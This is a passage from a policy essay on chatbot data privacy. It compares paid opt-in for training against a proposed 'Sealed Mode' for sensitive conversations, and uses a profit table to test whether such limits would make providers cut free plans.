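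Banning training unless the user opts in and gets paid would do the most for people who now share their conversations without knowing it. Providers would bear the direct cost, and users would lose too if too few people opted in to keep the models improving. Poorer people would probably sell more of their conversations, because a small payment means more to them, but they would at least be paid, which they aren't now. Only the user would be paid, even when the conversation is about someone else, such as a brother's drinking. A payment rule would also need a cap like California's, or companies could raise their prices and hand the increase back as payment.

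Christakis's proposal, called Sealed Mode, is narrower. A provider would offer a clearly labelled space for sensitive subjects, starting with health and wellbeing, with six protections on by default:

- no training on the conversations, apart from safety exceptions defined in advance;
- a separate memory that the user can see and delete, and that never feeds into ordinary chats;
- no ads, and no use of the conversations to choose ads elsewhere;
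- short retention;
- staff access only in exceptional cases, under fixed criteria and with a record;
- tighter access controls and regular independent reviews.

Unlike a temporary chat, it could remember a user's medication from one week to the next. Christakis argues that the technology exists, citing Apple's Private Cloud Compute and a similar system that Meta built for WhatsApp. To ensure that providers keep their promises, he suggests measures ranging from public commitments to certification or a seal from regulators, and he insists on some independent check.

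Sealed Mode would most help people who use a chatbot because they can't afford a therapist. Providers would pay for the separate systems and lose data from some of the most revealing conversations. They would also see less of what happens in a crisis, when monitoring might save someone. The mode would also be hard to use consistently, because people don't sort their lives by subject. A man who mentions his panic attacks while drafting a letter to his boss probably won't be in the sealed space. If a provider sold the mode only to subscribers, it would exclude the people who need it most.

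### Whether limits would shrink free access

The main objection to all of these remedies is that companies might cut back their free plans if they could use less data. The versioning example, in which each free user costs the provider $2 a month, can show when that would happen. Assume that 7% of users opt out under the current default, as in the UK survey, and that 30% would opt in under an opt-in rule. The table shows the provider's monthly profit or loss per 100 free users if data is the plan's only source of revenue.

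| Rule | Data worth $8 per user | Data worth $4 | Data worth $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on by default, free opt-out | $544 | $172 | −$107 |
| Opt-in without payment | $40 | −$80 | −$170 |
| Opt-in with a $1 payment | $10 | −$110 | −$200 |

If the data is worth $8, the free plan stays profitable under every rule. If it is worth $1, the plan already loses money, so the provider must be running it for some other reason, such as ads or future subscribers, and a privacy rule removes only a small part of the reason to offer it. The objection is strongest in the middle column, where an opt-in rule turns a profit into a loss, but no outsider knows which column OpenAI or Google is in.

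Even there, a provider has choices besides closing the plan. If it cut message limits so that each user cost $1 instead of $2, the unpaid opt-in plan would earn $20 with data worth $4. Users would lose some messages but still have a chatbot. Anthropic ran a free plan without default training until 2025, and Proton runs one now.

The objection is weakest against free opt-outs and Sealed Mode, which would leave most ordinary conversations available for training, and stronger against paid opt-in. A regulator that wanted to try paid opt-in could require it first for health and other sensitive conversations, where sharing does the most harm. The provider would then lose only part of its data.
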